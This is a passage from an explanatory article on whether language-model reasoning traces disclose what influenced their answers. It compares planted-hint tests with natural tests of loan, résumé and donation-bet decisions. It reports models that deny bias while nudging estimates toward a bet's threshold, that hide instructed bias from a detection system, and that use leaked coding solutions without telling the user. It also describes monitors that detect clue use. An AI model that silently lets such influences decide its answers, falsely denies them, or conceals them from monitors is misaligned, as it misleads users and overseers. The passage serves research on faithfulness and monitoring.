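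Single cases remain uncertain here too, though less so than with the loans. At a bias of 0.8, eight in nine favourable estimates would be biased. The researchers also drew one raw trace from Opus 4.8 at random from those that denied bias and reached a favourable answer. The good cause would benefit if the model estimated more than 30 million giraffe spots. One of its calculations came to 29.25 million. The model wrote that this was close to the threshold, reconsidered its numbers, and raised the spots per giraffe from 250 to 300. Later it wrote that it should not let the bet affect the estimate, and answered 35 million. A reader can reasonably suspect this trace because the model revised its numbers just after comparing its total with the threshold, whereas Thompson's refusal contains no comparable clue.

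### Omission, false denial and concealment

Cases called "unfaithful" can differ in what they show about the model. Omission requires only that something affected the answer and the trace left it out. False denial requires a statement that the influence was absent. Concealment also requires that the model had some access to the influence and withheld it. The loan results are evidence of omission and the donation bet is good evidence of false denial, but neither establishes concealment.

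A false denial may reflect poor self-knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal computation combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. It had no obvious reason to hide its actual method, so it probably couldn't access that method and gave the textbook explanation instead.

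Some of the denials in the donation bet may also express sincere intentions that Claude fails to carry out. But Betley and colleagues find it striking that the model doesn't notice its own repeated revisions, and they conclude that it either lacks self-awareness or is being dishonest.

Models can conceal an influence when told to. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test with deliberately biased models, the secret instructions warned Gemma 3 27B that a detection system would read its response, and it mostly kept the bias out of its reasoning. This shows that the model can follow instructions to hide something, but it is hardly evidence that Claude hides the influence of ethnicity on its loan decisions without being asked.

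### Experiments that would decide

Running both versions of a single application many times would show whether an attribute affects that applicant's chances. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% and a 60% chance of approval would require about 390 responses to each version. Detecting an effect of 3.7 points would require nearly 3,000. The best candidates are close cases, where the effect is probably larger than average. Repeated runs would replace the estimate of 76% for Thompson with a direct measurement of how much ethnicity changes the chance of a loan. They couldn't show that ethnicity caused a particular refusal unless the model nearly always refused one version and approved the other.

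Exchanging traces between the two versions would test whether the stated reasoning does any work. A researcher would take the reasoning that Claude wrote for the Caucasian applicant, cut it off before any verdict, paste it after the African American applicant's file and let the model decide. Doing this in every combination might give approval rates like these, which are invented:

| | Reasoning written for the majority version | Reasoning written for the minority version |
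|---|---|---|
| **Majority application** | 60% | 68% |
| **Minority application** | 62% | 70% |

Suppose the full effect is 10 points, with changing only the reasoning accounting for 8 and changing only the application for 2. This would support the nudge account, because most of the influence would pass through the text. If the numbers were reversed, the reasoning would be mostly rationalisation, and Barez and colleagues' harsher description would fit. The researcher would have to remove any words that revealed which version the reasoning came from, and check that pasting text in didn't itself change the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues have released their code and raw results, so much of the material already exists.

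The exchange would not settle whether a nudged trace is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava could accept the 8 points as proof that the reasoning matters, while Barez and colleagues could still object that the reasoning left out a critical cause. They would agree on what the model had done, so their only remaining disagreement would be over what "faithful" means.

Testing for concealment would require evidence of what the model can report. A researcher could show it both applications in a separate conversation and ask which one it would be more likely to approve. Suppose it reliably predicted its own bias, and did so better than another model could from the same files, but still denied the bias while making decisions. Poor self-knowledge would then be a much less convincing explanation for the denial.

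## What natural tests add to planted-hint rates

Anthropic has said in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that planted hints no longer work as a test of Claude. It reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". If a model ignores the hints, there are no changed answers to check, so natural tests would be the only way to find out what its reasoning omits.

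The claim appears to be wrong. In August 2026, a researcher tested Chen and colleagues' six hints on 30 models, including ten from Anthropic, and all of them still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older ones, but far more often than the system cards implied. The effect varied greatly by hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever adopted a user's wrong opinion, but what looked like leaked grading code affected it far more than any other wrong hint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and rarely acknowledged it, at least in the summaries of their reasoning.

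All 30 models acknowledged hints less often when the hints pointed to the right answer, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of those right answers did not depend on the hint, because right hints were counted only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try. Excluding every question that a model solved at least once in five unaided attempts removed about 41% of cases and cut the gap to 19 points. The rest of the gap may arise because a model has less reason to mention a hint when it can argue for the answer on its merits. The same may apply to loan and résumé decisions, where a model can usually argue for either outcome.

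The older figures now look unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints that changed its answer, but Young measured 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, using more explicit hints and a different judge. In the August rerun, the figure was close to 39% when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the traces and much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traces.

Developers' faithfulness scores can measure something other than whether a model acknowledges what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports slightly more "unfaithful thinking" than in Claude Opus 5 and less than in Claude Mythos 5. The term covers anything in the trace that would importantly surprise someone who had read only the reply. A loan refusal influenced by ethnicity would therefore count as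 faithful if neither the trace nor the reply mentioned ethnicity.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were still in the project's files, for example in a reverted change. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic calculates this rate both over all tasks and over only those where the model found the solution, but doesn't specify which it used where it reports the 70.1%. The test covers only the final message to the user, so the model may have acknowledged the leaked solution more often in its traces.

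### What each rate counts

| Test | What it counts | Out of | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint | All answers the hint changed | When this hint works, does the trace disclose it? |
| Planted preference | Answers that follow the preference with no stated decision to do so | All eligible answers given with a preference in the prompt | How often does a user get silently tailored answers? |
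| Reversed factual questions | Pairs with mostly the same answer both ways, in line with a wider leaning | All pairs, including those answered correctly | How often does the model systematically contradict itself? |
| Files with one detail changed | Flips whose traces cite the detail | All flips, including chance ones | When the decision changes, would a reader learn why? |
| The same files | Approvals with the detail minus approvals without it | All pairs | How much does the detail matter overall? |
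| Automated search | Factors with a significant effect that traces cite in at most 30% of flips | All factors that entered testing | Which unmentioned factors deserve a closer look? |
| Donation bets | The minimum number of biased estimates whose traces deny bias | All estimates made with a bet | How many assurances of honesty must be false? |
| Logged conversations | True claims about causes that a reader ranks above false ones | All pairings of a true and a false claim | Can a reader tell what caused an odd reply? |
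| Behavioural audit in a system card | A severity score for surprises in the trace | All simulated investigations | Does the trace contain anything the reply hides? |

Putting three of the figures reported so far on a single scale would be misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% on reversed questions is 2 pairs out of 4,834, counted without reading any traces, and a lower figure is better. The 0 of 63 for résumés covers only decisions that flipped, and a lower figure is worse. A 40% articulation rate also covers only changed answers, but each of those answers switched to the option that the hint named. By contrast, some of the 63 résumé flips probably happened by chance, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

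Subtracting from 100% doesn't give a disclosure rate, because the other 99.96% of question pairs include many with no influence to disclose and others where a leaning was too weak to produce the same answer at least 15 times out of 20.

A more useful common unit is the share of all cases in which something changed the answer and the trace didn't acknowledge it:

$$\text{silent influence rate} = \text{influence rate} \times (1 - \text{acknowledgement rate})$$

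If hints change 30 answers out of 100 and the traces acknowledge 12 of those, the silent influence rate is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. Models can compare differently on this rate than on acknowledgement alone. In Young's tests, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 39.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh out of 12, at 68.3%. But hints changed Qwen's answers twice as often (44.6% of runs, compared with 22.4%), so both models have a silent influence rate of roughly 14%.

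In the résumé test, interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points and no response acknowledged the influence, which suggests a silent influence rate of at least 10%. We can't estimate this rate for the reversed questions, because that test doesn't record how often models acknowledge a leaning in their traces. Even the résumé and hint figures describe different situations, since hints of that kind are rare in ordinary use.

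### Four possible advantages of natural tests

Natural tests may expose influences that models rarely mention. When ethnicity was the detail that varied in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, only 5 of 290 traces from flipped pairs mentioned it. Some flips happened by chance, which lowers that rate, but even if all five mentions came from the roughly 89 flips beyond those expected by chance, the rate would be under 6%. No model in Young's tests had an overall rate nearly that low. But planted cues can also go largely unmentioned, and some combinations of model and hint came closer to that rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged only 16.7% of the claims about an earlier conversation that changed its answers.

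It is harder to establish that natural tests reverse conclusions about a model's faithfulness. Betley and colleagues note that recent Claude system cards report high faithfulness overall, with exceptions related to the model's awareness of graders and tests, while the same models often deny being biased in the donation bets. This is a good reason not to generalise from the cards, but the two results don't conflict. A model could score very well when its reasoning traces are compared with its replies, even if it leaves the same influence out of both.

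Results from hints and bets diverge for GPT-5.6, which rarely admitted to following hints but had the smallest bias of any frontier model in the donation task. The first result measures whether the model discloses an influence and the second measures how well it resists one, so the difference isn't a reversal.

Natural tests can find factors that nobody thought to plant, which is their clearest advantage. The automated search found only three that an ordinary demographic audit would probably have missed, but the work on logged conversations found stranger ones, such as misleading names in a piece of code. Natural tests can also detect effects on something other than the answer. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. However, finding a factor doesn't show that reasoning traces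 omit it, and the main work on logged conversations ran without those traces.

Natural tests also show whether an influence is large enough to matter. Hint tests measure how strongly a hint, such as a stolen answer key, affects a model, but that wouldn't help a bank. A bank would want to know about a 6-percentage-point difference in loan approvals, which is 60 extra approvals per 1,000 applications like those tested. Natural tests can also show that an influence is small. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad behaviour, the model was more lenient when told that Claude had written them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

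### Where planted hints work better

A strong hint yields far more cases to examine than the loan applications do. In Young's tests, the five hints that added text changed about a third of the answers. At that rate, 1,490 questions would produce about 510 changed answers, nearly six times the number of excess flips from 1,490 loan applications.

Hints also make single cases easier to interpret. In the August rerun, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. The prompt included a line of code that marked option B, appointing a legal guardian, as correct. In its trace, R1 repeatedly argued that the woman was competent and that doctors should respect her refusal, but it also kept returning to the code and at one point decided to follow it. Its reply chose B and defended the guardian as a prudent safeguard, without mentioning the code. That answer would be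 hard to explain without the code's influence. By contrast, the chance that ethnicity decided a typical flip in favour of a minority loan applicant was only about 76%.

Even so, the two judges disagreed about R1's trace. Claude Opus 4.8 counted it as acknowledging the hint and Claude 3 Opus did not.

Developers know the cause in each planted-hint case, so they can use hints in training, as Hase and Potts did. Betley and colleagues suspect that value leakage is harder to train away, because their questions have no single right answer and one response can't reveal a bias.

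Repeating a hint test also takes little time or money. The August rerun took about 28 hours of one person's time, with an automated research system running the experiments. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 changed answers. Such repeat tests raised the doubts about R1's 39% figure.

### When the model needs its reasoning

A model can use most of these influences, planted or natural, without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested influences that take work to use.

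METR gave models maths problems they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of options A to D, which made a lucky guess very unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others were puzzles, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how often each model could solve a clue when it had to answer immediately. None of the models tested needed written working for three of Anthropic's original hints, including the professor's opinion.

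For the clues that models had to work through, METR examined 21,272 traces and found only three in which a model plausibly hid the steps and failed to mention the clue. This standard is looser than the articulation rate because a trace can pass by showing the steps, even if it gives a false source for them. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts that trace as faithful in a relaxed sense. Under the stricter rule that a trace must acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even on hard clues.

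A monitoring model that saw the problem, trace and reply but not the clue detected clue use 99.3% of the time and raised false alarms in 3.8% of cases without a clue. It did about as well on clues that needed no working out. METR also describes a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues, which found that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

METR's models used the clues so often partly because of a specially written prompt. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to ordinary tasks is that decoding a clue looks very different from solving a hard maths problem, whereas a loan refusal influenced by ethnicity can look just like one that wasn't.

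A name on a résumé resembles METR's easiest clues because it also influenced models that answered only Yes or No. The donation bets are a mixed case because Claude's traces contained both denials of the bias and the revisions that produced it.

A model's failure to mention ethnicity in a loan decision is therefore weak evidence that it could hide a plan requiring many steps, and METR's high detection rate is equally weak evidence that a reasoning trace would reveal bias in lending.

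### Where the cue reaches the model

Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message. Gema and colleagues found that models less often state a decision to tailor an answer when the cue arrives through a tool. The share of all eligible answers that were silently tailored was also higher with tools for all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

The second measure gives a different result for some models. OLMo 3.1-32B had the largest gap in stated decisions, but it seldom followed preferences that came from a tool, so it did little silent tailoring in those cases. The GPT-OSS models often followed preferences without stating a decision to do so.

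Models were also less open about preferences they had to infer, and unclear material doesn't fully explain why. For the 11 models that rated the cues for clarity, Gema and colleagues estimate that a gap in openness of 13 to 14 points would remain if direct and indirect cues were equally clear.

Gema and colleagues instructed models to give the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this did not reliably help. The difference in silent tailoring between tools and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On all three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because silent tailoring to user messages increased, so reporting only the difference would have made the instruction seem to work.

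A rate measured with hints in the user's message may therefore overstate how much an assistant would disclose about information from stored memories or files. Résumé tests that put the file directly in the prompt could also overstate disclosure if an employer's system would fetch the file with a tool.

### What to report with either kind of rate

Anyone who publishes a planted-hint rate or a natural one should include:

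1. The number of cases tested, answers that changed, and changed answers whose traces acknowledged the influence. A percentage alone can hide its denominator.
2. The size of the influence, with a confidence interval, next to the acknowledgement rate.
3. How often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, and how many of the counted changes could be due to chance.
4. The exact wording of the hint or edit, whether it points to a right answer, whether the model has to infer its meaning, and whether it arrives in a user message or through a tool.
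5. Whether the influence also appears when the model answers without reasoning.
6. The text the judge read (the raw trace, a summary or the reply) and the other details in the labelling procedure described earlier.
7. The model version, reasoning effort, system prompt, hosting company and test dates.
8. How the researchers chose the cases, which ones they dropped, and which models they used while designing the test.
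9. For a rate of zero, the highest true rate that the data allow.
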